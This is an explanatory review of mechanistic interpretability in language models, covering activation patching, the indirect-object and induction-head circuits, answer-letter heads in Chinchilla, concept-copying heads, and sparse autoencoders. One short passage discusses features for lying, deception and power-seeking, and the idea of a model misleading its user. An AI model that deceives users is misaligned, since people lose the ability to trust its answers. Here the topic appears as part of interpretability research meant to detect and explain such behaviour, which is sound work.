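# How far mechanistic interpretability has moved from single-word behaviours to complex capabilities of large language models

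## What counts as a simple behaviour, and why the charge was made

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of numbers that an automatic training process has set. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but nobody writes the procedures the model uses to add two numbers or recall where a building is. Researchers try to recover these procedures from the trained network, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software without the source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

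In recent years, researchers have published detailed explanations of several behaviours, such as completing a repeated phrase or picking the right name to end a sentence. Critics answer that these are the easy cases, because each involves predicting one particular word, while the capabilities that make LLMs useful or dangerous involve many steps, or depend on quantities that never appear in the text. Judging this criticism requires knowing what an explanation in this field consists of, which requires some knowledge of how a language model produces a word.

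### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It then computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A long answer therefore takes hundreds or thousands of runs, each with the earlier output as part of its input.

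Within a single run, every token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers. It begins as an embedding, which depends on the token at that position, and then passes through the layers of the network, each of which adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

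where $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has made its addition. The final vector is thus the embedding plus a sum of contributions, one from each component along the way. Much of the field rests on this fact, because a sum lets a researcher ask how much each component put in.

The two kinds of component do different work. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a "query" vector, and at each position up to and including that one a "key" and a "value". It compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream at the current position. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at "of" may put most of its weight on "Tower" and so bring information about the building to the place where the answer has to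 come out. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without any access to the others:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ usually expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, called neurons. The function $\sigma$ then transforms each number nonlinearly, in the simplest version by setting negative ones to zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, summarises the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into the logits.

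### Features and circuits

Some neurons behave simply, such as one that might be strongly active at the word "blue" and nearly inactive elsewhere. But many others respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, which makes it harder to use neurons as the units of explanation. The leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons and so encodes them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

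Researchers therefore look for features, usually directions in the space of activations (the numbers that a run produces, as opposed to the fixed parameters). On this picture a vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the text:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

A common tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues require two things before they count a feature as representing a concept: its activity should predict the presence of the concept, and changing it should change the related behaviour. A feature that meets both requirements may still not be the only place where the model encodes the concept. For example, researchers can find a single direction that pushes a chat model towards or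 away from refusing a request, yet miss other structures relevant to refusal.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. It is described as a graph, with the components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Some studies look for one circuit for a whole task, represented by a dataset of examples. Others trace the computation for a single prompt, as attribution graphs do for one output token at a time.

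### Activation patching, worked through

It is easy to draw a plausible circuit, so the evidence has to come from interventions. In the most common one, activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another run and checks whether the output changes. Bereska and Gavves use the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", where the question is which components carry the building's location to the answer.

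1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, the "clean" input, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the "corrupted" input. The model favours Paris.
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the building's name, with the stored value from the Colosseum run. Let everything after that point proceed as usual.
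4. Look at the answer. If the model now favours Rome, although the prompt still reads "Eiffel Tower", the overwritten activation carried information that is enough to settle the location.

In practice the effect is a matter of degree, so researchers choose a number $M$ to measure it. A typical choice is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". With invented figures, let $M$ be 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 1 on the patched run. The patch has raised $M$ by 5, and a standard way to express this is as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

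$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.625.$$

This single component restores about five eighths of the difference. The ratio can exceed one or fall below zero, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same $M$.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. If either of two components alone is enough to produce the answer Rome, patching one of them from the clean run into the corrupted run reveals its effect, but spoiling one in the clean run shows nothing because the other still produces the answer. If the answer requires both components, restoring one has no effect, while spoiling one destroys the behaviour. In real models, some components also take over only after a researcher has disabled another, so a component can look idle in one test and important in the next.

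Researchers test a whole circuit by keeping its activations and replacing those of everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model's behaviour. Many researchers also require that removing the circuit damage the behaviour. Few small circuits pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, which is loosely how much the chosen measure of behaviour varies from case to case. The figure is rough, and they cite no study for it.

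### Three ties to tokens

The complaint that interpretability explains only behaviours "tied to particular words" runs several things together. The term "token-aligned" seems to have no standard definition in the literature, so a working one has to do. An explanation is token-aligned if at least one of the following holds:

- Output: the study scores the behaviour at one next token, as with "Rome" against "Paris".
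- Prompts: the study needs prompts that match position by position, so that the same slot holds "Colosseum" in one and "Eiffel Tower" in the other.
- Internal units: the neuron or feature that the study identifies responds to particular tokens, like the neuron for the word "blue".

These ties can occur separately, so an experiment that measures a single output token can still uncover something abstract inside the model. The landmark experiment has the output tie and the prompt tie by design, but it doesn't establish what the internal unit represents. The activation that flips the answer could stand for the word "Colosseum" or for the property of being in Rome. Changing the wording to "the great amphitheatre that Vespasian began" would help to distinguish the two. Similarly, a feature for financial institutions should be active at "bank" in a sentence about loans, inactive at "bank" in a sentence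 about rivers, and active where the text refers to a lender without using the word.

"Non-trivial capability" here means a capability that depends on intermediate values or abstract variables that need not appear in the prompt or the answer. When a person adds 47 and 38 on paper, for example, the carried 1 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Recalling which city the Colosseum is in may take only a lookup, with no intermediate value. Difficulty for humans is a poor guide to this distinction, since an obscure date can be hard for a person to remember and still take a single retrieval.

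### Why patching favours matched prompts and short answers

The definition of a circuit allows for answers longer than one word, but the tools make those answers hard to study. Patching needs a number $M$, which is easy to choose when a task has one correct token. It is much less clear what to measure if the question is why a model wrote a persuasive letter, because no logit stands for "persuasive". A researcher could score the first word, but the interesting choice may come two hundred words later. By then the patched and unpatched runs may have produced different texts, so their token positions no longer correspond. Barez and colleagues observe that most current circuit-discovery methods find the graph behind one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many generated tokens remains hard to trace and summarise.

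The faster methods depend even more directly on the single number $M$. Testing each of a model's many connections by patching is slow. One automated procedure deletes connections in turn and keeps those whose removal shifts $M$ by more than a threshold, but it needs a separate run of the model for each connection tested. A faster approximation, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection at once from two forward runs and one backward pass. It computes how steeply $M$ changes with each activation, so it cannot be used without $M$.

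The clean and corrupted prompts should be identical except for the difference under study, because any other difference could also explain the result. If one prompt were a question and the other a statement, a patch might transfer "this is a question" along with the location. The prompts' token positions must also correspond, because each activation belongs to a layer and a token position. Overwriting position five in one prompt with position five from the other makes sense only if both hold corresponding material, and names that split into different numbers of tokens break that alignment. Researchers usually solve this by using a template with slots. Bereska and Gavves list the work of designing such templates and counterfactual datasets among the method's limitations. Attribution graphs don't need a corrupted prompt, but they still explain only one output token.

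A template also limits what the result means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an intervention supports a claim about how an edit affects some metric, such as the average change in token probabilities, over a set of prompts. This is narrower than a claim about how the model does the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of the same task can share few connections and can reproduce the behaviour poorly on one another's examples. One apparent skill may therefore involve several mechanisms, and a circuit averaged over the dataset may blur them. The paper proposes grouping the examples by how similarly the model processes them, then looking for one circuit per group.

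Researchers have good methodological reasons to prefer simple tasks, which allow clean comparisons. But as a result, the best-supported explanations in the literature are for tasks with templated prompts and one-word answers.

### The charge

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, an agenda of 18 open challenges by more than 40 researchers. They call the methods of mechanistic interpretability "quite primitive" and hard to scale. They write that the field had so far found circuits explaining at least 95% of the variance in model behaviour only for "highly toy problems". Their example is "modular division", a kind of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, as when five hours after nine o'clock is two. (The work they cite seems to have concerned addition,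 as Bereska and Gavves describe it.) In their chapter summary, they extend the criticism to other ways of explaining a model, including probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off its activations, and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They conclude that none of these could efficiently yield faithful explanations at the 95% level for tasks of "non-trivial complexity".

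They had specific obstacles in mind. Any subnetwork could in principle be the circuit, so the number of candidates grows rapidly with the size of the model. Procedures that delete one connection at a time may be infeasible on very large models and may miss backup components. A person usually has to look at examples and form a hypothesis about what each feature means. When researchers had GPT-4 do this instead, a later check found many of its labels wrong or ambiguous. The choice of examples can also mislead, since the same neuron may appear to represent one thing on one dataset and something else on another.

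This judgement dates from April 2024, when the paper first appeared, with a journal version that September, so it does not cover later work. It also combines two conditions, a demanding level of completeness and a non-trivial task, and an explanation could meet either without the other. Partial explanations of larger systems already existed. Bereska and Gavves, writing in the same year, pointed to circuits in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for choosing the right name and for comparing numbers, and to work on multiple-choice questions, though they too called these behaviours narrow. A circuit that accounts for 70% of a behaviour fails the 95% test but may still be informative. How much is enough depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to make sure a model will not do something dangerous, the cause of the danger could lie in the unexplained 30%.

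Another version of the charge concerns how researchers select tasks, and it does not go out of date in the same way. Critics speak of "streetlight interpretability", after the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. If researchers pick tasks because their methods work on them, a long list of successes gives little evidence of how the methods would do on a capability chosen for its importance. Barez and colleagues similarly complain that papers often present well-chosen examples or capabilities on which a method does well, and may leave out failures and coverage figures. The complaint about narrow tasks also still appears in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), among others.

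The natural defence of studying simple behaviours is that a science begins with simple cases and that what researchers learn from them will carry over to harder ones. Whether it does is partly an empirical question. The universality hypothesis holds that the same features and circuits recur across models. In its strong form, a mechanism found in a small model on an artificial task would also appear in large models. In its weak form, models converge on analogous solutions but implement them with different components. Bereska and Gavves find evidence for the weak form but not for the strong one. This gives the defence some support, but a result from a simple case is still at best a hypothesis about harder cases, and researchers have to test it on them.

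### Four questions for any claimed explanation

"Simple" and "complex" are too vague to sort the evidence. Four more definite questions do better:

1. Does the study score the behaviour at one token?
2. Does the method need matched prompts?
3. Does the internal variable survive rewording?
4. How many dependent steps does the study trace, and for what share of the behaviour?

A yes to the question about scoring is compatible with a rich computation, as the carried 1 shows, but it leaves open whether the explanation would extend to a paragraph. A need for matched prompts limits the range of inputs over which anyone has tested the claim. Rewording bears on whether the internal unit stands for a word or for an idea, and it allows a measurement. Let $s$ be the change in $M$ that an intervention causes, and compute it for several paraphrases $x'$ of the same prompt. Barez and colleagues propose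 the score

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s(x'))}{\mathbb{E}[s(x')^2]},$$

averaged over prompts. It equals one if the intervention has an identical, non-zero effect on every paraphrase, and zero if the effects cancel out on average.

The question about steps has two parts because either figure alone can make a result look better than it is. A study can trace a long chain of steps on a handful of prompts for which the method happened to work, or account for nearly all of a behaviour that has only one step. Steps are dependent when a later one uses the output of an earlier one, so ten heads that all copy the same name in parallel count as one step. In the landmark experiment, the answer is scored at one token and the prompts match. Nobody can tell from the two prompts alone whether the variable would persist if they were reworded. The patch identifies one step, the transfer of a location, and with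 the invented figures it accounts for 62.5% of the difference between a single pair of prompts.

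## Copying names, repeated text and answer letters

The landmark prompts involve a single transfer of information. The best-known circuit in a language model has several interdependent stages, although its task seems hardly more demanding. The model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

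### Choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, does this. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with random places, objects and names, using only names that are a single token. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but an average probability of only 49%, since other words can also follow "to".

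A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The researchers found heads for each stage by working backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from one head to the components they had already identified, using activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for a drop in the score. In the order in which the model runs them, the stages are:

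1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal there and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads. This steers the name-movers away from both occurrences of "John".
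3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the names in the sentence, now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they find there into the output.

The signal between these stages mostly encodes position. When the researchers replaced the early heads' output with output from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same place, the score barely changed. Altering the position signal lowered the score almost as much as patching the inhibition heads. The circuit therefore passes along something like a pointer to the repeated name, and this pointer appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. So even this standard example of a simple behaviour uses an intermediate value, like the carried 1 in addition.

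The full circuit contains 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues give as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. This share is small partly because each head counts only at the positions where it matters; the circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads. To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average taken over sentences with unrelated names. The score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The 87% is a ratio of averages, not a share of variance, so it is hard to compare with the 95% standard that Anwar and colleagues apply. The test also covered only attention heads and left the MLP layers running as usual. When the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They left the question of what these layers contribute for later work.

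A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while missing parts. When the researchers disabled all the name-mover heads at once, the model's score dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. So they added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit passed for randomly chosen sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original effect. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head version, but did worse on the random sets.

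### What happens when both names repeat

If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating Mary's name too, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The explanation therefore identified a weakness, but it doesn't account for the model still being right in most cases.

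In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's score divided by the model's, so 1 is ideal.

| Prompt | Model's score | Circuit's score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
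| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain because of how researchers isolate a circuit. On the original prompts, only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes a path into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". On the new prompts, the test still blanks out the path from the second "Mary". The inhibition heads then receive a signal about "John" alone, which happens to be the right name to suppress. The full model works differently, because one of its inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

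The 26 heads seem to have held up better than the three-line procedure that is supposed to summarise what they do. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same heads with some extra connections. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a task about the colours of objects used most of the same components.

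IOI remains a popular test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the single-token answer is easy to score, the template varies in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with earlier studies. These reasons are sensible, but they also fit the critics' complaint that researchers choose tasks because they are easy to study.

### Finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed

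The IOI circuit has a second way of marking the repeated name. Some heads at the second "John" attend to "went", the word after the first "John". These are induction heads, and their usual job is to continue repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write their rule as $[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$. In words: find the earlier occurrence of the current token, then copy what followed it. Take this sequence, one token per slot:

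The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat | → sat

The rule needs two heads in different layers. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and raises its logit. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", and so on through the sentence.

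The study scores one token at a time, and the induction head copies a token, but its rule is not tied to particular tokens such as "cat" and "sat". The researchers identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English would not help.

Olsson and colleagues proposed a much bolder hypothesis, that induction heads might provide most of the in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The researchers measured it by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Of the 34 models they studied, all those with more than one layer abruptly improved at in-context learning early in training, just as induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers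 had no removal experiments for their largest models and described the evidence for those models as correlational.

Later work supports the narrow claim about copying better than the broad one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which then predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance. Without them, a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it examined, but removing the strongest one had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Where removing it did matter, removing the MLP layer at the same depth mattered at least as much.

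*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead changed training to ignore a model's errors on any token that an induction circuit could have predicted, so that training would encourage copying less. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and copied much less, but they could still use examples in the prompt to learn tasks whose answers weren't in it. This is evidence against the view that induction heads are the basis of in-context learning in general.

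The most complete account of how induction heads form covers only a modified transformer trained on a minimal copying task, and nobody has explained the process as precisely in a large model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in this simple setting stays within 19 dimensions of parameter space, and observed that three of these account for the induction head's appearance.

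### Picking the answer letter in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) asked whether the tools used on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, would also work on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting, and limited the study to six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

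The model has to find the right answer among four options and then output its letter. Converting an answer to a letter is a separate skill. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when scored on the letters, about what guessing would give, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. It had some of the knowledge but could not express it as a letter. The large model scored 68% on the letters.

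Because the final vector is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each component directly added to the logit of the right letter. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) made up 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers patched these components' activations from one question into a run on another, the model mostly switched to the letter that was right for the first question.

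The "correct letter" heads are the most interesting of these. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the label of the right option, say C, and raise the logit of "C". Other heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, attend to the text of the right option and carry information from it to the final position, where it enters the queries of the correct letter heads. Those queries then match best with the key at the right label. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance.

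The researchers guessed that the compressed version stood for "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the separators between the options or removing the opening sentence made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the log probability of the right letter. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did the task poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The variable inside these heads is therefore partly a position in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D. A short description in words would have hidden this, and the researchers found it only because they tested prompts other than those they had used to develop the explanation.

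The account also starts late in the computation. One of the questions asks when, according to Marx, religion would disappear. The right option is that a socialist revolution would remove the need for capitalist ideology; another option has church attendance falling below 15%. The content gatherers attend to the line about revolution, but nothing in the circuit explains why they attend to that line rather than another. Earlier components must already have done at least part of the work of deciding which option is right, and Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left that part out. Even a perfect understanding of the letter heads would not show whether the model had recalled a fact about Marx or ruled out the implausible options. MMLU exists to test knowledge, so the circuit covers the part of the task that matters least for that purpose. The study does establish that the tools run on a large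 model and find recognisable structure there.

### Heads that copy meanings instead of tokens

Olsson and colleagues had already noticed a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that continued repeated random tokens and also helped with translation between English, French and German. Copying one token at a time cannot fully explain translation, because the French "pommes de terre" splits into more tokens than the English "potatoes". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that models have two sets of copying heads. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the cat example, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The idea comes from psychology, where some patients with brain injuries can understand a written word without access to its spelling, such as one who read CANARY aloud as "parrot".

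To find concept heads, the researchers used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They built a prompt of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". In the corrupted version, other random tokens replaced everything in the first half, so there was nothing left to copy. They then patched one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run at the position just before the second "w", and measured the effect on "ax" one position later. The score for head $h$ is the average gain in probability,

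$$\mathrm{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\right],$$

where $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other terms and $c_2$ is the second token of each. A head that carries only the next token would supply "w", which the prompt already contains. If a head raises the probability of "ax", it has probably carried the whole word. For token heads, the researchers used random tokens and measured the effect on the very next one. The two rankings had few heads in common at the top. The heads also looked in different places, with token heads attending to the next token and concept heads to the end of the next word.

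Feucht and colleagues then disabled heads of each kind while the model copied or translated lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, removing concept heads damaged the model's ability to translate words and produce synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token heads stopped it from copying nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since either kind of head is enough for that. When they removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence exactly, it paraphrased instead, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and leaving phrases out. After the same change, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form that did the same thing.

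The separation is less clean in Pythia-6.9b, where removing token heads also damaged translation. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in that model, which had much less training. Even in Llama-2-7b, the difference was weaker for single-token words. The list experiments also scored only the first token of each answer.

The researchers also ran a patching experiment with two prompts, one asking for a translation from Spanish to Italian and the other for a translation of a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the end of the Spanish prompt to the end of the Japanese one. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model then tended to write "child" in Chinese, taking the meaning from the first prompt and the language from the second. In some language pairs, patching a different set of heads, which carry the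 task instead of the word, could change the output language without changing the meaning.

This experiment is less tied to tokens in all three respects. The researchers let the model generate up to ten tokens and accepted any of several correct translations, so no single next token decided the result. The two prompts were in different languages and didn't need to match position by position, because the researchers patched only at the end. The information the heads carried also survived a change of language, a harder test than a paraphrase. The experiment still concerns the meaning of one word or name, and it shows how a model moves that meaning from place to place but not how the model arrived at it.

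The same heads can be used to separate meaning from spelling inside a vector. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) combined the weights of the top 80 concept heads into one matrix and transformed individual words' vectors with it. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, counting a success when the right word was the nearest of all the words in the task. This worked 80% of the time with the transformed vectors and 47% with the raw ones. A matrix built from the token heads worked better for spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Accuracy on such verb forms was lower than on capital cities, and the researchers could not easily identify why.

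## Whether learned features stand for words or for ideas

Feucht and colleagues could separate a word's meaning from its spelling because they knew what to look for and designed a test for it. Researchers who don't know in advance which properties a model represents usually train a second network to find them. Whether the resulting features stand for words or for ideas depends on both the model and how this second network works.

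### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied them in a toy model simple enough to understand fully. A small invented case shows how superposition produces them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics, and each topic activates them in a fixed proportion:

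$$\text{cooking} = (1, 0), \quad \text{tennis} = (0, 1), \quad \text{tax law} = (0.6, 0.8).$$

The first neuron now responds to both cooking and tax law, which are unrelated. The activations can also be ambiguous, since a text about tax law at strength 5 produces (3, 4), and so does a text about cooking at strength 3 and tennis at strength 4. If few texts combine cooking with tennis, this ambiguity is rare, and the network can represent a third topic with few errors. Superposition is therefore most useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts.

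### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token position. An encoder converts $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

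Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the classic version, training adjusts the parameters to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The sum grows with the number and strength of active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

Suppose the decoder has learned the three topic directions, the biases are zero, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the activations are (3.1, 3.9). Two possible codes compare as follows:

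| Code (cooking, tennis, tax law) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 3.9, 0) | (3.10, 3.90) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| (0, 0, 4.98) | (2.99, 3.98) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The code with only tax law active has the lower loss, although its reconstruction is slightly off. If the text was about cooking and tennis, the SAE has identified the wrong concept. Sparsity is an assumption that few concepts occur at once, and the features are accurate only to the extent that this assumption holds.

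Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), for example, used about 16,000 features, with $k$ set to 20, to describe the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b. This is a small open model from Google whose vectors contain 2,304 numbers.

An SAE describes the contents of a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input $h$. Its error term is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat{y}(h)\|^2$, where $\hat{y}(h)$ is the prediction it builds from a sparse list of features. Because a transcoder approximates the layer's computation, researchers can replace the layer with it and trace which earlier features activate which later ones. Attribution graphs rely on a version of this idea. The approximation is imperfect,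 so some of the layer's output always remains unexplained.

### Features that cross languages and images

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic, and extracted millions of features. According to the usual summaries of the paper, some of these features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were active for the same concept in several languages and in images. Images are a harder test of whether a feature stands for an idea than reworded sentences are, because a photograph contains no word for the feature to match. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by fixing a feature at a chosen strength.

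Other features seem to depend on a speaker's attitude. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post named after the paper, Willison picks out one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. The same compliment can be sycophantic or sarcastic, so if the labels are right, the difference must come from the context.

The features that attracted the most attention concerned lying, deception and the pursuit of power. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warned against inferring too much from their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without having the ability or tendency to lie. A deception feature might be active both when a model summarises a spy novel and when it misleads a user, so its activity alone would not distinguish the two.

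Even a feature that reliably identified deception would only locate the concept. Explaining deception would require knowing what activates the feature and what later components do with it, including how the model represents the truth, how it comes to say something else, and where these two processes interact. Steering shows only how the feature affects the output. Similarly, Lieberum and colleagues found heads in Chinchilla that attend to the right answer, but not how the model identified that answer as right. Researchers may therefore find a feature for an abstract idea without tracing any of the steps that would explain the behaviour.

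### Interpretable features in random networks

An SAE produces features without names, and there are too many for people to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore ask an LLM to label each feature using passages where the feature is most active. They then test the labels. In one test, called fuzzing, researchers give an LLM a label and passages with highlighted tokens, and ask it to judge whether the highlights match where the feature was active. A high score means the label predicts the feature's activity.

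Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high automated interpretability score means that a feature reflects something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained models, even though a random model cannot predict text and should contain no learned ideas. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

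The control suggests why. In a random network, each word begins with the same embedding wherever it appears, and the random layers preserve enough of that regularity for an SAE to find. One feature from a random model was active at "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or Asics shoes. A feature from another random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The LLM described this feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority, which sounds like an idea but has little to do with what the feature tracked.

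Heap and colleagues needed a measure that would separate such features from abstract ones, so they looked at how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. For each feature, they took the passages where it was most active and added up its activation at each token. If $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

In the passages printed for it, the "trainers" feature has all its activity on one token, so $p = 1$ and the entropy is zero. An invented feature for lending, with its activity divided equally between "loan", "mortgage", "lender" and "repay", would have an entropy of 2 bits, using logarithms to base 2. If 80% of the activity fell on "loan" and 10% on each of two other tokens, the entropy would be about 0.9 bits, which would suggest a feature mostly tied to one word.

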